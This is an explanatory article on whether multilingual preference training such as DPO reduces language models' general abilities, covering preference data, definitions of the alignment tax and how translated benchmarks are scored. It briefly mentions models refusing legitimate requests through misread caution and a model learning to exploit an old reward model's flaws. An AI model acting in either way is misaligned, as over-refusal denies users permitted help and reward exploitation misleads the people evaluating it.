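# Does multilingual alignment reduce a language model's general abilities? The evidence from MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and TruthfulQA

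## How language models are trained on preferences in many languages

Multilingual preference training takes place late in a language model's development. Developers collect pairs of responses in several languages, one better and one worse, and adjust the model to make the better response in each pair more likely. They want the model to serve people who write in Spanish, Korean or Swahili as well as those who write in English. The adjustment changes parameters that store what the model learned earlier about chemistry, history or arithmetic, so it could damage that knowledge. Several research groups have looked for such damage using translated versions of four multiple-choice tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and TruthfulQA) and have reported none.

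### From raw text to preference pairs

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true next token more probable. To predict well, the model must learn grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning in every language with enough text.

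Pretraining does not require a language model to be helpful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. Given the prompt "¿Por qué flota el hielo en el agua?" ("Why does ice float on water?"), a pretrained model might write more exam questions instead of answering, because questions on web pages often come in lists.

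Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. People write good responses to sample prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them, again by next-token prediction. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, most of them in English. After SFT, a model usually answers the question about ice. But SFT data contains no examples of responses to avoid.

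Preference training adds comparisons between answers. Suppose a model is asked in Spanish why ice floats and gives two answers, "Porque el hielo es menos denso que el agua líquida" ("Because ice is less dense than liquid water") and "Porque el hielo está frío" ("Because ice is cold"). A Spanish speaker marks the answer about density as better. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response make one preference pair. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expertly written answers.

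The older way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores a response to a prompt. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Developers then have the language model write responses to new prompts and adjust it to raise the scores, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning used about 31,000 more. Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

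### Direct preference optimization

RLHF takes a lot of computation because developers have to train several models and keep generating text during training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO is now one of the dominant methods, and most of the multilingual work uses it or a variant.

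The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is high reward with little drift. For any reward $r$, the model that best meets this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

It takes the probability that the old model gave to a response $y$ and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Estimating it is expensive, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward:

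$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to minimize, that developers can compute from the language model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

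The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its parameters.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model as it was before this stage.
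- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of these two probabilities. It is above 1 if training has made the response more likely and below 1 if less likely.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that developers choose in advance.

In an example with invented numbers, the reference model gives the density answer a probability of 0.010 and the "cold" answer 0.020, so the wrong answer starts out more likely. The two models are identical when training begins, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training doubles the probability of the density answer to 0.020 and halves that of the "cold" answer to 0.010, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, and their logarithms differ by 1.386. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.139, $\sigma$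 gives 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same change lowers the loss to 0.405.

The coefficient thus sets how far the model must move before the loss on a pair becomes small. To bring $\sigma$ up to 0.9 with $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the density answer against the "cold" answer must grow to 81 times what they were in the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, they must grow about 3.5 billion-fold. Over 200 tokens, this takes a factor of only about 1.12 per token, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A smaller $\beta$ therefore allows the model to drift further from its starting point. Among multilingual experiments, *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) used 0.5, while *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used 0.1.

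DPO's loss measures how the model being trained has changed relative to a fixed reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how DPO uses the reference model to include RLHF's penalty on drift implicitly. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference model also affects the size of the update, which is larger for pairs that the model, relative to the reference, still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

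The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely. If the probability of the density answer fell from 0.010 to 0.005 and that of the "cold" answer fell from 0.020 to 0.0025, the loss would be 0.626, the same as when the density answer's probability doubled. Many multilingual variants, including the method in *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), add a second term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

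### Why preference data is scarce outside English

The DPO loss has the same form whatever the language of the prompt, so the obstacle is a lack of data. Raw text for pretraining exists in many languages, if only as religious texts, but preference data requires someone to compare two responses. Dang and colleagues call high-quality preference data "virtually non-existent in many languages". Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) add in *Reuse Your Rewards* that developers should ideally collect new comparisons from time to time, since a model can learn to exploit the flaws of an old reward model.

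*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared eight earlier general-purpose preference datasets and found that only one, Open Assistant, was multilingual. The paper's own dataset, from NVIDIA, has 40,476 samples, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. About 800 of those comparisons are in Spanish, one of the most widely spoken languages in the world. UltraFeedback, a popular English dataset, has about 60,000 comparisons.

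Preference data in languages other than English is scarce partly because it is expensive to collect. NVIDIA's project required three to five independent annotators per sample, and those working on the multilingual part had to be fluent in the language. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour to build Meta's Community Alignment dataset. It is the largest exception to this scarcity, with 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English. The non-English shares of two well-known earlier datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, were 0% and 1%. Even so, Community Alignment covers only four languages besides English: French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Researchers still design methods for languages with almost no preference data. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM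 Alignment*, built one for cases where the target language has only 100 preference pairs.

### Three ways around the shortage

The simplest remedy is to translate English data. Lee and colleagues took 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and had an OpenAI model translate them into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. This is cheap and works for any language that a translation system handles. But Dang and colleagues point out that translated text has an unnatural style that the model may pick up, and that repeating the same pairs in every language leaves the data with little variety. They also note that Okapi, an early family of models built on translated preferences, did worse than later multilingual models with no preference training. The preferences in UltraFeedback also came from GPT-4 rather than people, so the Swahili translation contains no judgments by Swahili speakers.

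Some researchers use the flaws of machine translation to build preference pairs. Dang and colleagues translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. For each prompt, they paired a response that one model had written directly in the target language with a machine translation of another model's English response. A reward model ranked the translated response lower 91% of the time, so the pairs mostly train the model to avoid the style of translated text. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, found no earlier multilingual preference dataset of this kind that was public. They used machine translations that people had corrected, treating the corrected version as preferred and the raw one as rejected. These pairs reflect human judgments of translation quality, which provide little information about whether an answer is helpful.

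Another remedy is to have the model generate its own preference pairs. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott had a model write 64 responses to each prompt in each language. They used the response that a reward model scored highest as the preferred one, and a response that scored well below average as the rejected one. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, used no outside judge. They assumed that the model's English answer, once translated, is better than its answer in a weaker language. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CM-Align*, object to using English as the standard because some English responses are poor and distort training in every other language.

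The remaining option is to reuse a reward learned in English for other languages. Wu and colleagues used reward models from one language to improve summaries in another, for instance an English reward model for Spanish summaries. Across 30 language pairs, an AI judge preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 58.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% when the reward model was trained on translated data. The reward model in *CroCo* was trained only on English preferences, yet it picked the better of two responses 88.2% of the time across 23 languages. Its multilingual base model probably explains much of this. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate reward model by deriving the reward from a model already trained with DPO in English.

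Preference training in English does not carry over fully to other languages. Dang and colleagues trained Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, on preference pairs and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those it gave before the training. The model trained only on English pairs won 46.4% of comparisons, which may still be a net gain because GPT-4 could declare ties. The model trained on pairs in all 23 languages won up to 53.4%.

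### Two meanings of "multilingual alignment"

Papers on this subject use "multilingual alignment" to mean two different things. Pokharel and colleagues use it for training a model on human preferences, or a stand-in for them, in many languages, which is the sense used here. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses it for transferring abilities from languages with plenty of training text to languages with little, so that a model that solves a problem in English can also solve it in Bengali.

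Training on users' preferences and training to improve reasoning are easy to confuse because they can use the same loss. In *MAPO*, She, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on mathematical problems in nine languages besides English. The preferred response was the one that a translation model could most readily turn into the model's own English answer, so the method used no human preferences. The training was meant to improve mathematical accuracy, and one model's average score on a test of word problems in ten languages rose from 41.2% to 57.4%. Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding is a borderline case. It also treats English answers as the standard, but it trains on general instructions and is meant to produce responses that users would prefer.

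When preference training is meant to improve responses, it might accidentally affect a model's ability in mathematics or geography. The DPO loss can't be used to detect this, because it depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the training pairs. The loss on the question about ice can fall while the model gets worse, or better, at naming the capital of Peru. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a model that has gone through preference training in many languages still knows as much, and reasons as well, as it did just before. Any general ability lost through the training is called an alignment tax.

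## What it means to say that alignment carries no tax

"Alignment tax" originally meant any extra burden involved in making an AI system do what people want. The earliest example in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. He credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent. The *alignment tax* page on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, includes developer time and extra computation in its definition, as well as lower performance. The worry behind the term is that developers have a reason to deploy unaligned systems if aligned ones cost more or work less well.

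Some researchers still use the term "alignment tax" broadly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, counts the difficulty of implementing a safety method as part of the tax. Papers on multilingual preference training use the term only for a drop in benchmark scores, a meaning that developed in a few publications from 2021 and 2022.

### How the tax became a drop in test scores

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether a very light form of alignment carries a tax. They wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and tested models of different sizes with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, where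 a model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. The formatting of the Lambada questions changed the scores far more than the prompt did, so a careless comparison could have suggested a tax that wasn't there or hidden a real one. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment might still carry a tax.

OpenAI found a larger loss a few months later, in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues compared the original GPT-3 with a version of the same size that had gone through SFT and RLHF. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the score on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, fell from 69.8 to 52.0, and the score for translating French into English fell from 39.9 to 26.6. Ouyang and colleagues called these losses an alignment tax and reduced them by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF stage, which raised the two scores to 69.9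 and 36.8.

Large models at Anthropic showed no such loss. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compares average accuracy on seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, before and after RLHF. Small models became less accurate, which the paper describes as "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no solved examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. The paper calls the improvements "alignment bonuses". Solved examples show a pretrained model what kind of answer the test requires. Because the bonus disappeared when the prompt included them, RLHF probably made the models better at recognizing the task rather than adding to their knowledge.

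In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, separated development, time-to-deployment and performance taxes. Development taxes are the money and effort spent on alignment, which Leike roughly guessed at 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost for InstructGPT. Time-to-deployment taxes are delays, about nine months for GPT-3. A performance tax exists when the aligned model does worse on some capability than the unaligned pretrained model. Leike suggested expressing performance taxes as extra compute. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match the pretrained model's performance, the tax is 100%. Most later papers have measured performance taxes in benchmark points instead.

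### Defining the tax

For a benchmark $b$ in a language $l$, the tax is the score before training minus the score after:

$$T_{b,l}=S_{b,l}(M_{\text{before}})-S_{b,l}(M_{\text{after}})$$

Here $S_{b,l}(M)$ is the score of model $M$ on benchmark $b$ in language $l$. A model that scores 57.0 on a Spanish version of MMLU before training and 56.4 after has a tax of 0.6 points. The tax is negative if the score rises.

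*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax less neutrally, as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which would make "no tax" a contradiction in terms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses "tax" in an unrelated sense, for the side effects that strengthening or suppressing one value has on a model's other values.

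Even with an agreed formula, the size and sign of the tax depend on which model counts as "before", as the InstructGPT results on HellaSwag show. This table gives the percentage of questions that each 175-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

| Model | No solved examples | A few solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained only | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| After SFT | 75.3 | 74.1 |
| After SFT and RLHF | 74.3 | 75.9 |
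| After SFT and RLHF with pretraining text mixed in | 80.7 | 82.0 |

With a few solved examples, the model trained with ordinary RLHF scores 3.2 points below GPT-3, which is a tax, but 1.8 points above the SFT model, which is a bonus. Without solved examples, it scores below both. The comparison with the SFT model is only approximate, because Ouyang and colleagues began RLHF from a slightly different SFT model, trained for less time and with some pretraining text.

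The taxes of successive training stages add up. On HellaSwag with a few solved examples, SFT lowered the score by 5.0 points and RLHF raised it by 1.8, for a total tax of 3.2 points. A late stage can therefore have no tax even when the model has already lost a good deal of its ability in earlier stages. A developer deciding whether to add multilingual preference training to an existing model needs to know the tax of that stage alone, but measuring the effect of alignment as a whole requires a comparison with the pretrained model.

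Researchers have used both baselines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts from the pretrained model's score, as Leike did. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) starts from a reasoning model just before its safety training. The multilingual experiments also start from models that had already been fine-tuned. For Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding (LIDR), Yang and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on instructions and preferences. For Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding (ICR), Yang and colleagues began with a Llama 3 model that had been through SFT and then DPO in English. The ICR paper also reports benchmark scores for the SFT model, but not for the pretrained one, so readers cannot calculate the full tax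 from its results.

The size of the tax also depends on how one combines scores across languages. Suppose alignment raises a model's score on a test from 60 to 62 in English but lowers it from 40 to 38 in Swahili. The average stays at 50, so the average tax is zero, but the worst tax is 2 points, and it falls entirely on people who write in Swahili. If nine users in ten write in English and the rest in Swahili, an average weighted by use even rises by 1.6 points.

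Averaging over languages also dilutes a loss. If one language out of six loses 3 points and the others do not change, the average falls by only 0.5. The main benchmark results for LIDR are averages over six languages and those for ICR are averages over five, with results for each language in appendices. An average is a reasonable summary of how a model does overall, but it cannot support the claim that no language lost anything.

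Finally, a tax means little unless we also know how much the training improved alignment, since training that changes nothing has no tax. Lin and colleagues, for example, tested model averaging, which blends the parameters of the model before RLHF with those of the model after it in varying proportions. When the blend contains none of the post-RLHF model, the tax and the gain in alignment are both zero.

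Lin and colleagues also tracked a 3-billion-parameter model's scores during RLHF. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions, including those from ARC, first rose and then fell. A researcher who stopped training early would have reported a bonus on those questions, but stopping later would have shown a smaller bonus or a tax. For this reason, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the tax at a fixed level of safety, as the capability a model loses when a stated method brings it from a stated starting point to that level. The same approach would work for preferences. If one method lowers scores by 0.2 points and makes users prefer the new responses slightly more often, while another lowers scores by 0.5 points and makes users prefer them far more often, the first may be the worse choice despite its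 lower tax.

### Three claims that "no tax" can make

When researchers report no alignment tax, they may mean any of these:

- No loss was detected. The scores did not fall, or fell by no more than chance could easily explain.
- Any loss is smaller than a stated margin. The researchers decided in advance how large a loss they would count as negligible, and their data rule out a larger one.
- There is no loss. The model is at least as good as before on every benchmark and in every language that the claim covers.

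It is easy to find no detectable loss with a small test, because almost any change in score could be due to chance. Ruling out a loss larger than the margin requires a large test. No finite test can show that there is no loss at all, because a loss could always be too small to measure.

The hypothetical model with a gain in English and a loss in Swahili shows how much the claims differ. Its gain and loss are assumed here to be the true values, meaning those we would measure with an unlimited supply of similar questions, and the margin is set at one point.

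| Claim | Average of English and Swahili | Swahili alone |
|---|---|---|
| No loss was detected | Almost certainly true | Depends on the number of questions |
| Any loss is smaller than one point | True | False |
| There is no loss | True | False |

With 100 Swahili questions, a fall of 2 points is a net loss of two correct answers, which could easily happen by chance. The researchers would probably detect no loss and could truthfully say so. With 100,000 questions, they would almost certainly detect the same loss in the same model. A margin of 3 points would make this loss negligible by definition, so the researchers would need to justify the margin separately.

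Published papers tend to move from the weakest claim to the strongest. In the LIDR paper, Yang and colleagues reported "no significant degradation" along with a slight improvement, then concluded in the next sentence that the training "did not introduce any alignment tax". In the ICR paper, Yang and colleagues saw no drop in scores and inferred that their method avoids the tax. The definition in *SAVeR$^2$* allows the same inference, since it sets the tax to zero whenever performance does not fall. If that rule were applied to measured scores, a model that had lost some ability but was tested on a lucky sample of questions could be assigned a tax of zero.

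In the "No Tax" case described by LessWrong, aligning a system does not reduce its performance, so nobody has any reason to deploy an unaligned one. A company choosing a training method needs a much weaker claim, because it can usually accept a small known loss.

### Forgetting, interference and refusal

A tax is a difference between two scores, whatever its cause. One possible cause is forgetting, which is when a model loses an ability during later training. Researchers often treat the tax and forgetting as the same thing. Lin and colleagues call the alignment tax "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue", and Yang and colleagues describe forgetting as "also known as the alignment tax". Forgetting explains the InstructGPT results fairly well, since mixing in pretraining text restored much of what the model had lost.

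A score can fall even if the model still has the knowledge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates forgetting, in which new training overwrites knowledge, from the alignment tax, in which the knowledge remains but is harder to bring out. It associates forgetting mainly with SFT and the alignment tax with preference training. Lin and colleagues, however, attribute losses from preference training to forgetting. It seems better to use "tax" for the measured loss, whatever its cause, and then look for the cause. If adding a few solved examples to the prompt restores the score, the model probably still had the knowledge.

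In multilingual training, interference between languages is another possible cause. A model uses many of the same parameters for all its languages, so changes that improve its Russian may damage its English. Yang and colleagues saw something like this when, as a comparison, they used SFT to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reproduce its own English answers translated into other languages. GPT-4 then compared the model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's average win rate over five languages rose from 14.7% to 18.3%, while its win rate in English fell from 24.9% to 21.9%. They attributed the decline in English to an excessive focus on the other languages.

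The fall in English is only suggestive, since win rates measure response quality, not general ability. It also doesn't show that the other languages were responsible, because further training on English answers alone might have done similar damage. To separate interference from ordinary forgetting, researchers could train one copy of a model on several languages and another on only one of them, with the same amount of data in that language. If only the multilingual copy got worse in that language, that would point to interference.

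Excessive refusal is different from a loss of ability. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, because it misreads the question as violent, may be as capable at programming as before. Leike counts refusals of legitimate requests as a performance tax, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists them as a symptom of the alignment tax. Such refusals do make a model less useful to its users, but counting them separately is clearer because researchers often score multiple-choice tests by checking which option the model finds most probable, without having it write an answer. The model cannot refuse in such a test, so it could refuse many more requests elsewhere without any change in its score.

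### The argument in five premises

The argument that alignment carries no tax is based on the observation that a model scores about the same on the four translated tests after multilingual preference training as it did before. Concluding from this that multilingual alignment does not reduce a language model's general abilities requires five premises, each of which could be false.

1. The starting model is the right one. This is false if the conclusion is about alignment as a whole and the starting model had already lost abilities in earlier alignment training. Comparing the pretrained model with the final one would settle it. The premise would also fail if the researchers tested the two models under different conditions, such as different prompt formats, which Askell and colleagues found can matter more than the alignment itself.

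2. The benchmarks measure general ability. To refute this, it would be enough to find an ability that people normally count as general, such as writing a coherent report in Korean, that declines while the four scores hold steady. Bad translations could also undermine the premise by making questions unanswerable. There is some reason for doubt from the start. Ouyang and colleagues warned that public language benchmarks do not reflect how people use these models. In their sample of requests from OpenAI's customers, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and only 3.5% asked it to classify something.

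3. The score changes are within noise. Here the evidence against would be a fall that chance cannot plausibly explain, in any of the languages that the claim covers. The most sensitive test compares the two models question by question, since two models can have similar totals while getting different questions right. An average over languages is not enough, because gains in one language can cancel losses in another.

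4. If researchers detect no loss, there is no loss that matters. This fails when the test is too small to rule out a loss that would matter. If a measured change of zero is compatible with a true loss of 2 points, and a loss of 1 point would be unacceptable, then the data have not settled the question. Such a result would not show that the model got worse. It would only remove the reason for believing that it did not.

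5. The result carries over to other methods, languages and models. One well-measured loss elsewhere would refute this in its general form, though it might survive for a narrower group, such as large models trained with DPO. Yang and colleagues' statements about their own training do not need this premise, but a conclusion about multilingual alignment in general does. Size is an obvious risk. Bai and colleagues warned that experiments on small models could mislead people about large ones, and in their own results RLHF harmed the small models and helped the large ones. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide either, because, as Canale points out, capability also depends on how much text a model was trained on.

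## What the four benchmarks measure and how they were translated

The argument that alignment doesn't reduce general abilities works only if MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and TruthfulQA measure those abilities. Researchers wrote all four benchmarks in English, and papers on multilingual preference training mostly use translations made by ChatGPT. A model's score depends on its knowledge, but also on mistakes in the questions, the quality of the translation and how researchers present the answer options. The presentation alone can change a score by almost 30 points.

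### The four tests in English

| Benchmark | Questions | Options | Score from guessing | Built to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 4 | 25% | Knowledge from pretraining |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4 | 25% | Common sense about everyday events |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | Usually 4 | About 25% | Reasoning about school science |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Varies | Roughly 20–25% (MC1) | Resistance to common misconceptions |

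MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and ethics. An invented question in its style is "A city caps rents below the market price. What is the most likely result?", with the options "a shortage of flats", "a surplus of flats", "higher wages" and "lower taxes". The benchmark is meant to test the knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining, so models are given few solved examples or none. It is therefore the most relevant of the four for checking whether alignment makes a model forget what it learned in pretraining.

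HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. A question might begin "A man leans a ladder against an apple tree and climbs it with a basket on his arm. He", and offer four endings, including "picks the apples he can reach" and "pours the ladder into the basket". The creators used a language model to write the wrong endings and kept those that other models misclassified as correct. People find the questions trivial, but models in 2019 often answered them incorrectly.

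The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) takes its questions from science exams for grades 3 to 9. A typical question would be "What causes day and night on Earth?" The multilingual papers use the harder part, ARC Challenge, which contains only questions that simple methods got wrong. Those methods looked up matching sentences or counted which words tend to occur together. ARC Challenge has 1,172 questions, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which is less than a tenth as many as MMLU.

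TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because they believe a myth. Its 38 categories include health, law, finance and politics. An invented example is "How long can a goldfish remember things?", where the popular answer of three seconds is false. A language model may repeat such a myth because it appears many times in the training text.

### Scoring an answer that the model never writes

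Researchers usually score these tests by log-likelihood, counting the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Scoring the question about day and night takes four steps.

1. The researchers' program gives the model the text "Question: What causes day and night on Earth? Answer:".
2. It adds one option, for instance "the Earth's rotation", and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of that option.
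3. It multiplies these probabilities, or adds their logarithms, and repeats the process for the other options.
4. It compares the totals and counts the question as correct if the true option has the highest one.

In symbols, the score of an option $a$ with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ after question $q$ is

$$s(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid q,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here are some invented probabilities for the question:

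| Option | Tokens | Probability | $s(a)$ | $s(a)$ per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Earth's rotation | 4 | 0.018 | −4.02 | −1.00 |
| the Moon's shadow | 4 | 0.002 | −6.21 | −1.55 |
| the seasons | 2 | 0.005 | −5.30 | −2.65 |
| clouds | 1 | 0.020 | −3.91 | −3.91 |

By total score, the model answers "clouds", which is wrong. "Clouds" scores higher mainly because it is short, since each extra token multiplies the score by another number below 1. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the score by the number of tokens, as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) does. The model then answers "the Earth's rotation". Others divide by the number of characters, or compare the option's probability with its probability without the question. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, calls the choice of correction somewhat arbitrary and notes that it affects how models rank.

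The example also shows how a benchmark score can change without any change in the model's knowledge. If preference training raised the probability of "the Earth's rotation" from 0.018 to 0.021, perhaps because the model now favors fuller answers, that answer would overtake "clouds" on total score, and the model would gain a correct answer.

In another common format, the prompt lists all the options with the letters A to D, and the program compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Each letter is normally a single token, so no correction for length is needed. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, calls this the multiple-choice formulation and calls separate scoring the completion or cloze formulation. It points out that separate scoring cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", which means nothing unless the prompt includes the other options.

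Many ARC questions have a similar problem, in that they are hard to answer without seeing all the options. Borchmann's example is "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", where "puppy" is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the questions, and it put 31% of ARC Challenge and 21% of ARC Easy in this category.

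### Two scores for TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has two multiple-choice versions, MC1 and MC2. MC1 offers exactly one true answer and gives a point if the model finds it most probable:

$$\mathrm{MC1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,s(a_i^{*})>s(a)\ \text{for every false option } a\,\bigr]$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $a_i^{*}$ is the true answer to question $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. MC2 allows several true answers and measures how much of the probability falls on them:

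$$\mathrm{MC2}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{a\in T_i}p(a\mid q_i)}{\sum_{a\in T_i}p(a\mid q_i)+\sum_{a\in F_i}p(a\mid q_i)}$$

$T_i$ is the set of true answers to question $q_i$, and $F_i$ is the set of false ones.

Suppose a model gives the true answers "For months" and "Long enough to learn a trick" probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and the false answers "Three seconds" and "Fish have no memory" probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02. If "For months" is the true answer in MC1, the model scores 0, because "Three seconds" is more probable. Its MC2 score is 0.04 divided by 0.10, or 0.40. If training then halves the probability of "Three seconds", MC1 rises from 0 to 1, but MC2 rises only to 0.50. A model that spread its probability evenly over these four answers would also score 0.50 on MC2, so 50% on MC2 is much less impressive than 50% on MC1.

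### Why a gain on TruthfulQA cannot make up for lost knowledge

Developers use preference training partly to make models more honest, so TruthfulQA tests something that alignment is supposed to improve. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA to check whether alignment had made the model more truthful, and used other public datasets to look for lost abilities. In the ICR paper, Yang and colleagues also list honesty separately from world knowledge and common sense, but they report all three under the heading of the alignment tax.

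Their own starting models show that training can change one test score much more than another. Before any multilingual training, ordinary DPO in English raised the average MC2 score over five languages from 44.4% to 50.8%, but raised the MMLU score only from 52.4% to 53.5%. DPO probably made careful answers, such as those that correct a false assumption, more likely than confident myths. The model is unlikely to have learned many new facts from the preference pairs.

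TruthfulQA scores do not reliably rise with ability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), who introduced the benchmark, found that the largest models were generally the least truthful because they had better learned the myths it asks about.

Averaging TruthfulQA with the other tests can therefore hide a loss of general abilities. If a model gains 6 points on TruthfulQA but loses 2 on each of the other three, the four-test average stays the same, even though the model got worse on every test of knowledge and reasoning. A lower TruthfulQA score would also be a problem, but it would mainly mean that the training had failed at one of its aims.

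The multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA are also a rough measure of truthfulness. For *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate the benchmark into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, and tested 12 models. The multiple-choice scores agreed less closely with human judges than a language model's judgments of written answers did. The models did best in English and worst in Basque, but the differences between languages were smaller than the researchers had expected.

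### The ChatGPT translations from Okapi

Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), who built the Okapi models, had ChatGPT translate English benchmarks so that they could test models in many languages. Yang and colleagues used these translations in both their experiments, on LIDR and ICR. They ran the tests in lm-evaluation-harness, a free program that formats the questions, collects the probabilities and calculates the scores. They put five solved examples in each MMLU prompt and none in the prompts for the other benchmarks.

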